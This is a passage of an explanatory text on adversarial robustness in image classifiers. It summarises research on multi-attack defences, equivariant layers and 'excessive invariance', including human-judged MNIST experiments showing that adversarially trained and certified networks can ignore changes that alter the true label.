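| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

RAMP, an earlier method for resisting several kinds of attack, did as well against pixel changes as a network trained on those alone, but it had almost no resistance to colour changes. During training, TaFD groups the known attacks by their frequency spectra and trains a small network to recognise from an image which group an attack belongs to. It then processes each new image with parameters specialised for the predicted group. TaFD's resistance was more balanced, but its accuracy against pixel changes was only a little over half of RAMP's. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't isolate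 its effect because the methods differ in many ways.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) investigates the opposite possibility, that layers equivariant to rotation and scaling can make a convolutional network more resistant to attack without adversarial training. Its networks combine these layers with ordinary ones, so they don't have to discard everything that changes under rotation, whereas the shift-invariant classifier of the two dots must discard the dot's position.

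### Ignoring changes that alter the label

In all the failures so far, a classifier changes its answer when it shouldn't. A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the true label has changed, which Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

To find such cases, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that they could run backwards. The network turns an image into as many numbers as the image contains. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these are the scores for the 1,000 classes, and the rest don't affect the final decision. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network's error on ordinary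 images was normal for its time, at 29.5% against 28.7% for the widely used VGG19. A gradient search produced similar images for a standard network, so the weakness doesn't come from the reversible design.

They blame the usual training loss, which does not push the network to use other features once some features predict the label. They tested this by adding to each MNIST training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no training errors, but its error was 73.80% on test images without the pixel. In a version where the background texture revealed the digit in training and was random in testing, its error was 87.83%. The reversible network's errors in these two tests were 57.09% and 73.71%. A modified loss, which penalises any information about the label in the ignored numbers, reduced these to 34.73% and 59.99%, which is still very poor for MNIST.

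Adversarial training can cause excessive invariance because it trains the network to ignore every change in the perturbation ball, including any that alter the label. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to label-changing edits than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured the effect with human judges in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

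To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, their program searches the training set for a 3 close to the 8. It rotates and shifts the candidates slightly, relying on the known invariances of digits, and then copies over the parts of the 3 needed to make the 8 look like a 3. They altered 100 test digits for each type of limit and asked 40 people to label altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label.

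| Limit on the alteration | Alterations that changed the human label | Agreement with people, undefended network | Agreement with people, network trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few changed pixels (26 on average when successful) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only the digits that people relabelled. In the middle row, the alterations stay within the limit used to train the defended network, and it kept the old label every time. The alterations in the other two rows exceed that limit, so the network's mistakes there don't contradict its claimed robustness. Few digits were relabelled, especially in the middle row, but the defended network agreed with people less often in every row.

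A mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent the problem. One network came with a proof that it would keep the correct test label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Across all 100 automatically altered digits, it matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. For 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the 0.4 limit alters the correct label, and people judged that some of these changes did.

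A smaller ball would avoid some of these errors but leave the network sensitive to larger harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues show that this tradeoff is unavoidable with a simple distance. If a distance always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, a program could classify any input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so defining the distance would be as hard as solving the original task. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same Euclidean distance as random noise that people don't notice.

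A designer who lets a 6 rotate too far makes the same kind of mistake, but rotations are easy to inspect, whereas a ball in 784 dimensions contains too many images for anyone to look through. Someone can view the digit at each whole number of degrees from −20 to 20, which takes 41 images, and see where it stops being a 6.

A network can learn to ignore changes that alter the label and still do well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model in which one feature, equal to ½ or −½, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to 1 or −1, nearly always matches the label in the cleaned-up data but has little connection with it in general. An opponent who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not of the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has almost perfect accuracy under attack, even though it ignores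 the feature that determines the label. MNIST has features like the second one. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in the data set, although people can write an 8 with thick or thin strokes.

If the designer knows that the second feature doesn't affect the label, training on copies of the examples with random values of that feature forces the classifier to use the first. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits before adding adversarial changes to the pixels. Their networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but the ones trained against large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.
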